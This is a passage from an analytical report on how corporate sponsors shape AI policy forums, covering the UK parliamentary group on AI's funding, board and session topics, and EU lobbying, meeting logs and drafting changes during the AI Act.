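The match between payers and board members was almost as close a year later. In APPG AI's 2024–25 programme, the board that advised on the agenda had 20 members. Nineteen came from the 19 organisations that the register named as paying for the secretariat, and the other came from Onfido, an identity-checking company.

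The board does not run the programme alone. The parliamentary officers chair the meetings, and the 2025–26 brochure (APPG AI, 2025) makes the secretariat responsible for delivering the programme. No public record shows how often the board makes suggestions or how often the officers reject them. But a board filled with sponsors did help plan the programme that legislators attended, and much less sponsor involvement can be shown for most forums.

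By June 2026 the board still had 20 members, 13 of them from companies. BT, Capgemini, Cognizant, CMS, Deloitte and Santander remained, but Osborne Clarke, EY and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had left. Meta held a seat, the first developer of large models to do so in these three programmes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit that studies similar risks, also had seats. Universities held four seats and the British Standards Institution one.

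This board looks more balanced than the previous one, but legislators would have difficulty finding out who paid for what. The current register entry names no sponsors, so it doesn't show whether Meta or the Future of Life Institute contributes money, or whether board seats are still linked to payment.

### Sponsors as speakers

The sponsorship money also helps to find witnesses. The 2023–24 programme lists "sourcing fantastic speakers" among its uses, along with research, publishing and events.

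The June 2025 session on privacy is the clearest case of sponsors filling the speaking slots. After John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, opened it, four people gave evidence, according to APPG AI: the head of trustworthy AI at Deloitte, a lawyer from Osborne Clarke, the head of data, privacy and AI risk at Santander, and a development lead from North Yorkshire Council. The first three worked for organisations that were paying for the secretariat at the time. They were well qualified, and a bank's head of AI risk probably knows more about how companies handle personal data than most campaigners do. But nobody, except arguably the Commissioner, spoke for the people whose data the companies hold.

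The witnesses at the January 2026 session with Yann LeCun were more mixed. One of the five came from Osborne Clarke, which had paid for the secretariat until the previous October, and another came from IFS, which had a seat on the board by June. The other three had no evident connection with the group's funding. LeCun is a Turing Award winner who would draw a large audience, so the secretariat did not need a sponsor's encouragement to invite him. Across the two sessions, four of nine witnesses came from firms that were or had recently been registered payers.

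LeCun's session also shows how the choice of speakers can leave an agenda item largely undiscussed. The session earned its third of a point for catastrophic risks from an agenda heading on AGI, but no speaker made the case for worrying about those risks, and the three industry witnesses spent their time on other subjects. None of the witnesses' talks would score for catastrophic risk, unless a generous coder counted Bob De Caux's proposal for incident reports on high-impact agents.

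The session fits the dismissal hypothesis, in which sponsors encourage doubt about catastrophe, but it is weak evidence. LeCun has been publicly sceptical of such fears for years, and he was not there as a sponsor. Whoever invited him may simply have wanted a famous scientist.

### What the programmes cover

The three programmes for 2023–24, 2024–25 and 2026–27 list 46 sessions in total, counting panels and joint events but not board meetings or receptions. Most are easy to classify under the coding rule.

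Sixteen sessions about using AI in a particular field, such as telehealth, banking, science or manufacturing, are hard to classify. A title like "AI Use in Healthcare & Telehealth" does not mention national growth or competitiveness, so it falls under "other" in the narrow count. But it presents AI as an opportunity that the country might miss, so it falls under the innovation framing in the wide count. The table gives both counts.

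| Programme | Sessions | Near-term harms | Catastrophic risks | Innovation framing (narrow to wide) | Other (wide to narrow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 12 | 4% | 0% | 21–88% | 8–75% |
| 2024–25 | 18 | 36% | 3% | 17–50% | 11–44% |
| 2026–27 | 16 | 49% | 5% | 27–40% | 6–19% |

In 2023–24, near-term harms got half a point out of 12, from a session on consumer data titled "Big Brother or Big Benefit?". The innovation framing got 2.5 points, from the other half of that session, a session on industrial strategy, and a panel on the government's AI White Paper. The panel's questions were about adoption and British leadership. Of the other nine sessions, eight were about uses of AI and one explained what AI is.

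The 2024–25 programme has whole sessions on generative AI and intellectual property, disinformation and deepfakes, cyber security, self-driving vehicles, and the effects of AI on spiritual and cultural life. All of these count as near-term harms. Sessions on privacy and on regulation are split between harms and innovation. Catastrophic risk comes up only in a session on the next generation of AI, where one question is how autonomous systems can stay aligned with society's values. That session received half a point for catastrophic risk, a generous score.

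APPG AI's 2026–27 programme goes further in the same direction, with sessions on welfare, consumers, young people, human autonomy, academic integrity and economic inequality. Even on the narrow count, four sessions have an innovation framing: AI Growth Zones, fusion energy, technology sovereignty and British leadership. Catastrophic risks score a third of a point for LeCun's session and half a point for the national security session, because the latter's agenda covers autonomous weapons.

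A second coder would classify some of these differently. In the last programme, for example, self-driving vehicles, young people's views and exam integrity could all go under "other". That would reduce the share for near-term harms from 49 per cent to 30, still far above the 4 per cent of 2023–24.

The programmes also list only planned sessions. Sessions on self-driving vehicles, manufacturing and AI hardware appear in the 2024–25 programme with 2025 dates and again in the 2026–27 programme, two of them under the same title, so some were probably postponed.

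### Did the money move the agenda?

The most striking result is the rise of near-term harms, which seems to have begun more because of outside events than because of any sponsor. The 2023–24 programme planned three sessions for the first five months of 2024, on smart cities, professional services and the metaverse, and none of them scores for near-term harms. The following programme lists five sessions for the same months. The metaverse session had gone, and there were two new sessions on near-term harms, one on intellectual property and one on deepfakes. The seven registered sponsors were the same in January 2024 as in January 2023. But by then generative AI was producing convincing text and pictures, artists and publishers were complaining about copying, and a general election was coming.

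After that the comparison is less clear. The group's Conservative chair, Stephen Metcalfe, lost the post in the July 2024 general election, and Labour's Allison Gardner and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones now share it. In October the list of sponsors grew from seven to 19. Either change could have affected the programme, and they came too close together for their effects to be separated.

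The group also has no unsponsored period for comparison. It began in January 2017, and its first entry with sponsors dates from the same month, so its own records cannot rule out selection.

The counts are more useful for ruling out explanations. They fit poorly with the distraction hypothesis, in which companies promote talk of catastrophe to draw attention away from present harms, because near-term harms became more prominent and catastrophic risks never rose above 5 per cent. They don't fit the simple version of the innovation hypothesis well either. On the wide count, the innovation framing fell from 88 to 40 per cent while companies still held most of the board. On the narrow count, it has moved between 17 and 27 per cent, a difference of one or two sessions.

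The programme also covers subjects that large developers might dislike. The May 2026 session on sovereignty had a heading on American domination of AI and included a question about how open-source models could reduce Britain's dependence. Meta, which has released open models, would have welcomed the question but perhaps not the heading. The description of June's session on young people opens with the statement that billionaires and entrepreneurs drive the AI agenda.

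Catastrophic risk was nearly absent from the group's sessions, scoring one and a third points out of 46, or about 3 per cent, and it was not the main topic of any session. The 2026–27 programme lists "AI Safety, Standards & Ethical Governance" as a key area, but none of its 16 sessions has that title. The Centre for the Governance of AI was a registered payer in 2024–25, and it and the Future of Life Institute now hold two of the 20 board seats, but this has not been enough to get a session on catastrophic risk. Lack of interest in Parliament is a poor explanation, since more than 70 parliamentarians signed a letter about superintelligence in September 2026, although the group had fixed its programme by then.

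This omission would be what Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision if somebody had kept the subject from coming up, but there is no sign that anybody did. Six sessions a year leave room for few topics, and the officers might reasonably put benefit claimants and exam boards first. The omission is also what one would expect from sponsors who sell advice. A law firm can offer both a speaker and a service on deepfakes, privacy and liability for self-driving cars, but it has very little to sell in response to a proposal to halt the development of superintelligence.

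### Google, data centres and the other technology groups

The AI group's funding is unusually widely spread, across 19 payers, while other technology groups have had much more concentrated funding. Big Innovation Centre also acts as secretariat for groups on blockchain and digital finance. Its *Driving digital transformation with APPGs* describes them as a "unique opportunity for industry" to engage in making policy.

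The data centres group is the most relevant to AI, since companies train and run their models in data centres. According to Parallel Parliament's *Data Centres APPG* (2026), the group aims to promote cross-party understanding of data centre development, in support of economic growth, resilience and innovation, and to scrutinise the sector's difficulties over energy and planning. Under the coding rule, this stated purpose falls mostly within the innovation framing. The two payers, Google and ARK Data Centres, both want data centres built. Google also seems to have had a connection with a group on digital creators. Until June 2026, that group's public enquiry address was a mailbox named "youtube" at iNHouse, the consultancy that runs the data centres group.

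Technology firms have given £383,700 to the group on the internet, communications and technology. One company that makes AI for defence has given over £69,000 to the group on technology and national security. These sums look modest beside what such companies spend on lobbying, but a secretariat costs little, so a small payment can cover most of it.

The number of sponsors matters as much as the total they pay. If a sponsor covering one nineteenth of the AI group's costs withdrew, the secretariat would lose about £4,800 and would hardly need to change its programme. If Google and ARK split the data centres group's costs equally, either could withdraw about £20,000, half the value of the service. The data centres group is therefore a better place than the AI group to look for sponsors' influence, and it is new enough that researchers could follow its agenda from the first meeting.

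The size of a group's membership affects how far any influence can reach, though wider membership would not remove the problem. The AI group's 2026–27 programme lists 30 of the 650 MPs in the Commons as members, in addition to its officers, but the list does not show who attends.

Some of the closest contact between companies and MPs happens outside these groups. Google has an AI scheme for MPs at Ditchley Park, a well-known policy conference venue in Oxfordshire. Google decides what the scheme is for, rather than being one sponsor among many, and the scheme has no board that includes a university or standards body. An APPG must announce its formal meetings and name its outside speakers in advance, but a private scheme has no such duty. Nor does the register of groups list private schemes or the unregistered "policy liaison groups" that some MPs have joined. Hospitality above the reporting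 threshold would appear only in the separate entries of the MPs who accepted it.

The scheme does not necessarily teach MPs to favour Google. Many MPs know little about AI, and a company that builds it can explain how it works better than most. But one would expect a company's own view of the risks to go unchallenged in a scheme like this, and there is no public agenda to show whether that happens.

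### Two readings of the same totals

Looking at all parliamentary groups together doesn't seem to get round these gaps, because the findings can be used to argue either for restricting the groups or that concern about them is exaggerated. The Guardian and openDemocracy examined about £25 million of support for the groups and found that over half came from the private sector. Cast From Clay, a communications consultancy, looked at the largest funders and found that none of the top five was a company.

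Companies can supply most of the money even when the largest funders are all charities. Suppose that 1,000 companies gave £13,000 each, and five charities gave £500,000 each. Companies would have supplied £13 million, more than half of £25 million, and the five largest funders would all be charities. The companies' share of the total shows how much the system depends on business, while the ranking of funders shows whether any single company dominates it. Neither measure shows who pays for the groups on a particular subject, which is what matters for whether legislators hear about some risks and not others. A charity that spends £500,000 on groups about homelessness has no effect on what MPs hear about AI, but philanthropic money for the group on future generations may have a large effect.

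The way the register records secretariats can also change who appears to fund a group. Policy Connect is listed as the source of support worth £100,501 to £102,000 for the All-Party Parliamentary Health Group, but the payers behind it include the medical technology company Becton Dickinson and several universities. Policy Connect is also the listed source for the group on assistive technology, where Microsoft is among 22 payers. Adding up the "source" column credits all of this support to Policy Connect. The descriptions name the companies but not how much each paid, so readers have to guess how to divide the band. The AI group's 2024 entry has the same problem, because the source column credits a think tank with a service worth over £90,000 and Deloitte with nothing.

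## Who paid and who was heard while the EU wrote its AI Act

British registers show who supports a particular parliamentary group. In Brussels, most public information is about lobbying as a whole: what companies say they spend on influencing the EU, and which officials and legislators they met. These records cover the years when the EU wrote the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence.

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, put duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and policing, and left most others alone. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Member governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, settled their position in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, which included duties for the models behind such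 chatbots. Negotiators from the three institutions then held private talks, known as trilogues, and reached a deal in December 2023.

### What the register and the meeting logs contain

Companies and trade associations on the EU Transparency Register declare a yearly lobbying budget in bands, such as €100,000 to €199,999. Consultancies and law firms declare what each client pays them. Since September 2021, organisations that describe themselves as non-commercial, including NGOs and many think tanks, have instead declared their whole budget and main funders. Every registrant picks its fields of interest from a fixed list. Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear?*, counted 17,269 registered organisations in April 2026, of which 47 per cent were companies and business associations and 27 per cent were NGOs.

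The register doesn't show how much anyone spent on the AI Act. Each company reports one figure for all its EU lobbying, so Apple's covers app stores as well as AI.

Registrants also supply the figures themselves, and nobody can fine them for mistakes. In 2025 two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, complained to the register's staff about entries that looked too low or too high. According to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), the complaint led to changes worth €47.7 million, of which only €2.45 million came from companies raising their figures. The rest came from reducing or removing entries. These corrections suggest that a total of every entry in the register could as easily be too high as too low. The two groups argue that published totals are too low because companies under-report,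 and some well-known firms may do so. The food company Danone, for example, keeps a Brussels office but in February 2026 cut its declared budget to about an eighth of the previous figure.

The meeting logs add names and dates. Throughout the period, commissioners and their senior officials had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. In Parliament, only rapporteurs, the MEPs who steer a bill, and shadow rapporteurs, who follow it for the other political groups, had to do so. Other MEPs could choose whether to publish theirs, and assistants had no duty to. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) quotes an assistant who said that successful lobbyists know it is more productive to meet assistants, because assistants do the drafting. Parliament has since extended the duty to all MEPs and their assistants, but Transparency International EU later found 88 MEPs who had declared no meetings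 since taking office.

### What the digital industry spent

The best-known spending totals come from the same two campaign groups. They added up the declared budgets of companies and business associations that lobby on digital policy, counting each budget at the bottom of its band except in the lowest band, as *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2023) explains. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) gives the totals as €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025.

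Part of the latest rise in spending comes from an increase in the number of organisations counted, from 651 in 2023 to 733 in 2025 (TechCentral.ie, 2025). The average budget rose by about 19 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the total. The ten largest spenders declared €40 million in 2023 and €49 million in 2025, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025), so their share of the total fell slightly, from 35 to 32 per cent. Most of the growth came from organisations outside the top ten, which would include recent arrivals in Brussels such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. However, Meta already declares the top band, €10 million or more, so the totals would not show any further increase in its spending.

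The years on these totals are also misleading. Registrants declare their most recent annual figures, so the 2023 total mostly reflects spending in 2022, and the 2025 total probably reflects 2024. Neither measures spending in 2023, when Parliament voted and the trilogues took place.

Technology is the biggest-spending sector, but not by a wide margin. In May 2026, technology companies that each declared at least €1 million declared a total of €73 million, compared with €66.75 million for the equivalent group in finance. The budget figures show that technology companies were spending heavily on lobbying in Brussels while the EU wrote the Act, but not how much of that spending went toward the Act itself.

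### Who met whom

For Schyns's report, a project called Parltrack copied the 35,287 meetings that MEPs had logged by mid-January 2023. Schyns counted a meeting as being about AI if its title or the related file mentioned AI in any language, or if it mentioned Parliament's special committee on the subject. Of the 1,012 such meetings, 565, or 56 per cent, were with companies (391) or trade associations (174). Another 154 were with public bodies, 130 with civil society groups and 127 with academics and think tanks. MEPs recorded no clear type of visitor for the other 36.

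The count of 565 covers meetings about AI of any kind and starts in 2019, about two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. A summary carried by PYMNTS, a business news site, therefore went too far in describing them all as meetings "on the AI Act". The count may also miss some meetings, because most MEPs did not have to log them, so the number of meetings on the Act could be higher or lower than 565.

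Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) found that, by October, MEPs had logged 277 meetings on AI that year. Of these, 185 (67 per cent) were with companies and trade associations, and about one in ten was with civil society. MEPs logged the most meetings, 67, in March, when the two MEPs leading on the Act proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk.

The most quoted figure comes from the same report. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Google had ten. On a day of trilogue talks in December, campaigners cited the industry share as 86 per cent in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*. The count excludes lower-ranking staff, who did much of the detailed work, and ends before the last weeks of bargaining.

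Euronews (2025) reported that companies accounted for nearly 37 per cent of the Commission's disclosed meetings on all subjects and trade associations for almost 30 per cent, about two-thirds in all. Under the Commission that proposed the Act, NGOs had 22 per cent of meetings with commissioners' private offices, according to a count cited by LobbyControl. In 2023, civil society had 12 per cent of the Commission's meetings on AI and industry had 86 per cent. These counts use different categories and periods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that industry had a larger lead on AI than usual, although most of its share reflected its usual access.

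The closest to an independent count comes from Transparency International, which campaigns against corruption, although it relies on the same official logs. Kergueno found 27,523 logged Commission meetings between December 2024 and April 2026, more than in the whole of the previous five-year term, mainly because many more officials now have to publish them. NGOs took part in 16 per cent of the meetings, although they make up 27 per cent of the register. Five hundred organisations accounted for 47 per cent of the meetings. The count covers all subjects, so it cannot confirm the 86 per cent figure for AI. Kergueno could not sort Parliament's meetings in the same way because MEPs enter the same organisation under different names.

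Some of the imbalance reflects the choices of legislators. Schyns found that MEPs from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and the liberal Renew group held 61 per cent of the industry meetings on AI but only 23 per cent of those with civil society. The Greens and the Left, which are much smaller, held nearly half of the civil society meetings and 13 per cent of the industry ones. Companies also choose whom to meet. In The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels*, Kergueno noted that large technology companies engage much less with the Socialists and Democrats than with the EPP, though both groups are large, and linked this to the EPP's support for deregulation. Because of this selection problem, a large number of meetings need not mean that many legislators changed their minds.

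A few well-organised NGOs could partly make up for having less money by meeting MEPs about as often as the largest companies did. Google had the most AI meetings with MEPs up to January 2023, with 28, but the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) came second with 18, ahead of Microsoft with 14. The digital rights group EDRi had 11, one more than Meta. Industry's overall lead in meetings came from the hundreds of other firms and associations that had one or two each.

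### The European Internet Forum

The EU body closest to a British all-party group is the European Internet Forum, which three MEPs founded in 2000. MEPs join free, while more than 100 companies, trade associations, universities and NGOs pay annual fees, which are the forum's only income, according to its *Political Leadership for Digital Society*. The forum refuses sponsorship for individual activities, so a company cannot simply buy a session on a subject it chooses. With so many paying members, losing one would probably make little difference.

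Under the Forum's statutes, companies propose most of the governing board, which sets the fees and prepares the budget. MEPs can neither sit on the board nor vote on the budget, but they sit on a steering committee and oversee the programme. Paying members can also help to shape the agenda. AALEP, an association of public policy advocates, lists this among the advantages of such forums on its page *MEP-Industry Forum*, along with meetings early in policymaking, when it says exchanges are most fruitful.

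The Forum calls itself neutral and takes no position on legislation. But the purpose set out in its statutes includes seeking "to promote the development and use of information and communication technologies". An MEP who thinks some uses of AI should not exist would have trouble agreeing with that purpose.

Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs leading on the AI Act, sat on the steering committee. On 7 December, evidently in 2022, he hosted a debate on the Act. The European Internet Forum's invitation promised a "reality check" on the final stages of the legislation. The other four speakers came from the Commission, the Spanish government, the software company ServiceNow and Philips, which makes medical equipment. None came from civil society. The European Internet Forum published a summary of each talk, so the talks can be scored with the rule used for the British group.

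| Speaker | Main concern | Near-term harms | Catastrophic risks | Innovation framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragoș Tudorache, MEP | Balancing a "human-centric" with an "innovation-centric" approach | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Kilian Gross, Commission | Rules based on risk, and supervised testing for small firms | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Nichole Francis Reynolds, ServiceNow | Similar rules worldwide, so that business and consumers benefit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
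| Koen Cobbaert, Philips | Legal uncertainty that could deter investment in devices | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Miguel Valle del Olmo, Spain | Coordination between authorities, and monitoring to detect incidents | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share | | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Valle del Olmo's talk was mostly about administration, and a stricter coder would put it under "other", which would cut near-term harms to 20 per cent. Either way, the innovation framing has the largest share. Both company speakers used it, but the MEP and the Commission official, who had the most influence over the text, also gave it half their weight. The absence of catastrophic risks is not surprising for a debate held a week after the release of ChatGPT.

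Other Forum events show no single pattern. One was a debate on a United Nations meeting about internet governance, which the European Internet Forum describes as covering AI governance, digital inclusion and cyber security. The debate included civil society and counts as near-term harms. A visit to a trade fair in Barcelona, with demonstrations of AI-powered networks, counts as innovation. An interview with Tudorache on transatlantic cooperation and a listing for a conference on governing AI both count as "other". If the December debate is split equally between near-term harms and innovation, those two categories each make up 30 per cent of the five items, "other" makes up 40 per cent, and catastrophic risks make up none. Five items from a programme more than two decades long are too few to show a tilt, but they do show that the format varies with the host and the subject.

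The study trips lean more clearly towards industry. In May 2023, a month before Parliament voted on the Act, the European Internet Forum took five MEPs to Israel to see its "innovation ecosystem". In 2026 it took five to the Barcelona fair, including Brando Benifei, who had led on the Act with Tudorache. The Forum thanked the GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, for its hospitality on that visit. The ban on sponsoring individual activities evidently allows this kind of help.

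### Other groups and sponsored events

Parliament also has intergroups, which are cross-party groups of MEPs interested in one subject, and looser unofficial groupings. Their chairs must declare outside support. One entry in a European Parliament list records that Water Europe, an industry-linked association, provides the MEP Water Group with a website, help with its opening event and staff to send invitations. The entry includes the association's Transparency Register number, so a reader can look up its budget and interests. Unlike entries in the British register, it gives no monetary value for the support.

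Other forums are harder to classify. MEPs lead the Kangaroo Group, which received up to €160,000 a year in membership fees from companies and associations and had its offices inside Parliament, according to Transparency International EU's *MEP-led lobby organisations*. SME Connect brings together MEPs and small businesses, but its supporters' network includes Amazon, Google and Meta. During the debate on another digital law, three MEPs complained to Parliament's president that SME Connect and similar organisations used "covert misleading ways" of influencing policy. Axel Voss, an EPP negotiator on the AI Act, told Schyns that SME Connect only hosts discussions and represents no position.

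Media companies sell such access too. In April 2022 Politico held an AI summit in Brussels at which Benifei and Voss both spoke. Google sponsored the summit, and one of its vice-presidents used it to explain the company's view of the Act. This might not appear in a log of lobbying meetings, because both MEPs were attending a news organisation's conference.

### Think tanks and the innovation message

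Companies also pay for research that legislators read. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that investigates multinational companies, traces the innovation framing through the EU's Digital Markets Act, Digital Services Act and AI Act. For the first two, SOMO found this framing in work by trade associations, think tanks and economic consultancies that took money from the companies affected. A leaked Google memo had described a plan to "reset the political narrative" with the help of academic and think-tank allies.

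Industry-backed groups made the same argument about the AI Act. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank partly funded by large technology companies, estimated that the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost a fifth. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE warned that Europe would fall further behind the United States and China.

A company could have its case made at a policy event without providing a speaker. In May 2021 the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, held a discussion with Apple on how the Digital Markets Act would affect small firms. Apple had no listed speaker, but two organisations on the panel, Allied for Startups and ACT, received money from the company. An MEP in the audience would have heard two groups speaking for small business that appeared to be separate.

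The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the parent of the Center for Data Innovation, told SOMO it was "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" to suggest that it would have reached other conclusions without company money. It said it had at times criticised large technology companies and supported reforms they disliked. Allied for Startups and ACT also denied that sponsors influence their positions. The consultancy Oxera, which wrote reports for Amazon, said its work was evidence-based analysis and not lobbying.

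ITIF is right that who paid for an estimate does not show whether it is correct, and the €31 billion figure should be judged by its assumptions. But ITIF's reply does not refute SOMO's main argument, which is that companies fund think tanks because the think tanks' analysis tends to suit the companies. SOMO accepts that the think tanks may sincerely believe what they publish. If SOMO is right, the funding would be a subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's sense.

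SOMO did not compare funded think tanks with unfunded ones, so its examples cannot show how much of the message depended on the money. Some of that message clearly had other sources. The French government wanted a national AI industry and objected to strict rules for the largest models, and 150 European companies signed a letter warning of a productivity gap with the United States. Those companies had their own commercial reasons, but they were not fronts for American firms.

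Estimates of industry's share of the European Commission's expert group on AI can depend on who classifies the members. The Commission set up the group in 2018, and its advice influenced the proposed AI Act. Schyns counts 52 members, nearly half of them representing businesses. SOMO counts 56, with 37 representing the technology industry. Both agree that nine of the academics and civil society members had funding ties to large technology companies. Industry was strongly represented on either count, but it had enough members to outvote the rest only on SOMO's.

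### What a meeting log leaves out

None of these counts shows which risks people discussed. A log entry that reads "AI Act" could refer to a conversation about biased recruitment software, loss of control or the cost of compliance. The entries also don't show that AI took up more of MEPs' time as the Act advanced. AI accounted for about 2 per cent of all the meetings MEPs logged in 2023, compared with nearly 3 per cent in Schyns's earlier count, which used a slightly wider definition.

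Corporate Europe Observatory suggested that the focus on existential risk in 2023 helped large technology companies by distracting from present harms and giving the companies access to senior politicians. Its meeting data can't test this, because it doesn't show whether the 84 meetings were about catastrophe or red tape.

In one of the few first-hand accounts from an MEP, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had demonstrated what ChatGPT could do, said it was doing all it could to make AI safe, and asked for "flexibility". She said members of Microsoft's ethics team had argued for voluntary commitments over binding ones. By her account, the companies acknowledged risk in general in both meetings and concentrated on what form regulation should take. But van Sparrentak favoured strict rules, and companies may have spoken differently to MEPs who did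 not.

Researchers can't easily collect more such accounts, because freedom of information requests don't cover MEPs' own meetings. In response to such requests, the Commission and some national governments have released minutes, emails and position papers in which the companies set out what they wanted.

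## What companies asked for in Brussels and how the texts changed

These papers allow a closer test than meeting logs do, because readers can compare a company's request with the drafts written before and after it. It matters whether the company asked before the change, how closely the new wording matches its request, who else wanted the same thing, and what happened to the company's other requests.

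The other requests are easy to forget. Corporate Europe Observatory found that during the final talks on the AI Act, Meta sent governments a 134-page document that reworded dozens of articles. A company that asks for that much will get some of it. Suppose negotiators rewrite 30 of a law's 100 provisions and make half of those more lenient. A company that asked for leniency in 60 provisions would see about nine requests met (60 × 0.3 × 0.5) even if nobody had read its paper.

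Most of the papers were obtained by campaigners, who have more reason to publicise company requests that succeeded than ones that failed. The method also works only on published texts, which was a difficulty in the earliest case.

### The expert group on AI ethics

The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI started work in June 2018 on ethics guidelines, with policy recommendations to follow. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives, including those from trade associations, among its 52 members. Four members were experts in ethics, and ten came from organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl of the European Consumer Organisation, who was a member, pointed out that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times: by an employee, by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, and by the group's chairman, who sat on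 SAP's supervisory board.

The group asked the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They drew up a list over several workshops. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members then pressed to remove the term from the document. Pachl said the head of DIGITALEUROPE, who declined to comment, had made sure the term was removed.

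The published drafts show only part of this. AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, released for consultation in December 2018, already titled the relevant section "Critical concerns raised by AI" and noted that members had not agreed on how far the items were concerns at all. The change from prohibitions to concerns had therefore begun before outsiders saw a text, and comparing the public versions would not reveal it.

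Metzinger's list looks different when set beside the law that the EU passed five years later.

| Proposed red line | Guidelines of April 2019 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | A concern | Outside the Act, which excludes military uses |
| Scoring of citizens | A concern | Banned where it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Automated identification by face recognition | A concern | Live use by police in public places banned, with exceptions |
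| AI systems that pass as human | A concern | A duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |

Three of the four red lines later returned as binding rules, though in narrower form. If Metzinger's account is right, the industry members who objected to them mostly delayed the restrictions rather than preventing them.

The December draft also had a passage on "potential longer-term concerns", which listed artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that reach their own moral judgements and act on them), and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. According to the draft, their probability was possibly very low, but the potential harm was in some instances very high. The final guidelines kept a short paragraph on longer-term concerns and moved the examples to a footnote, which says that many members thought them unrealistic, although Klöver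 and Fanta reported that the passage had disappeared completely. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) recalled helping Metzinger with text that did not make the final version, and shared Metzinger's disappointment.

Company money is a weak explanation for this change. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, had threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed, according to Klöver and Fanta. Floridi was not wholly separate from industry, as he had been due to join an ethics board at Google, but many academics without such ties also thought talk of superintelligence was a distraction. Smuha, the group's coordinator at the Commission, wrote in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that members argued about general intelligence until the last hour of the last meeting, and that the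 two sides often did not match the division between companies, academics and civil society.

Metzinger's wider charge was "ethics washing". Times Higher Education reported that he told university leaders companies were cultivating ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. In his slides for an event at the European Parliament (Metzinger, 2019), he called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called them deliberately vague but also the best in the world on the subject.

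Smuha replied that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so critics should not blame the group for writing them. Because the rules required consensus, no set of members could impose its view, and any member could have published a dissent, though none did. She also pointed out that the guidelines still say that if nobody can find an ethically acceptable trade-off, the system should not go ahead in that form. Metzinger acknowledges this in his slides. Smuha had run the process, and consensus gives both companies and their critics a veto, which may be how the red lines were removed. But a plan to prevent regulation is hard to reconcile with the group's second document, published in June 2019, which called on legislators to consider mandatory traceability, auditing and advance oversight of AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives.

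The charge of delay has more support. Pachl was drafting the policy recommendations with the head of DIGITALEUROPE. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group stopped that work in November 2018 because the ethics guidelines were running late, and it lost about five months.

In this case, catastrophic risks lost the most attention, while near-term harms stayed in the texts with weaker provisions. The first change fits the dismissal hypothesis, although academics did much of the dismissing. The case does not fit the distraction hypothesis, because nobody used catastrophic risks to draw attention away from near-term harms.

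### Rules for general-purpose models

Less than five years later, negotiators were discussing models with abilities that "may not yet be fully understood". From 2022 the main dispute was whether the AI Act should impose duties on developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models or only on firms that put them to risky uses.

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper, which TIME published the following June. In it, OpenAI argued that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied*, 2023). Microsoft and Google had already argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that set out to apply AI to a high-risk use. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) contrasted the paper with OpenAI's public calls for stronger guardrails. OpenAI answered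 that policymakers had asked for its comments and that the Act had changed a great deal since then, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*.

After reading the paper, Sarah Chander of EDRi concluded that OpenAI "got what they asked for", the International Business Times reported. The order of events only partly supports her. In December 2022 the Council did the opposite, applying some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but leaving the details to the Commission. By June 2023 Parliament had dropped its lead MEPs' plan to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all wanted the plan dropped, but so did Axel Voss of the EPP, who said it would cover many activities that were not risky at all.

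Under Parliament's replacement text, developers of "foundation models", its name for models that others can adapt to many tasks, would have to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of systems that generate text or pictures would also have to disclose that the output came from AI and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The companies had not asked for any of this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply, but later withdrew the threat.

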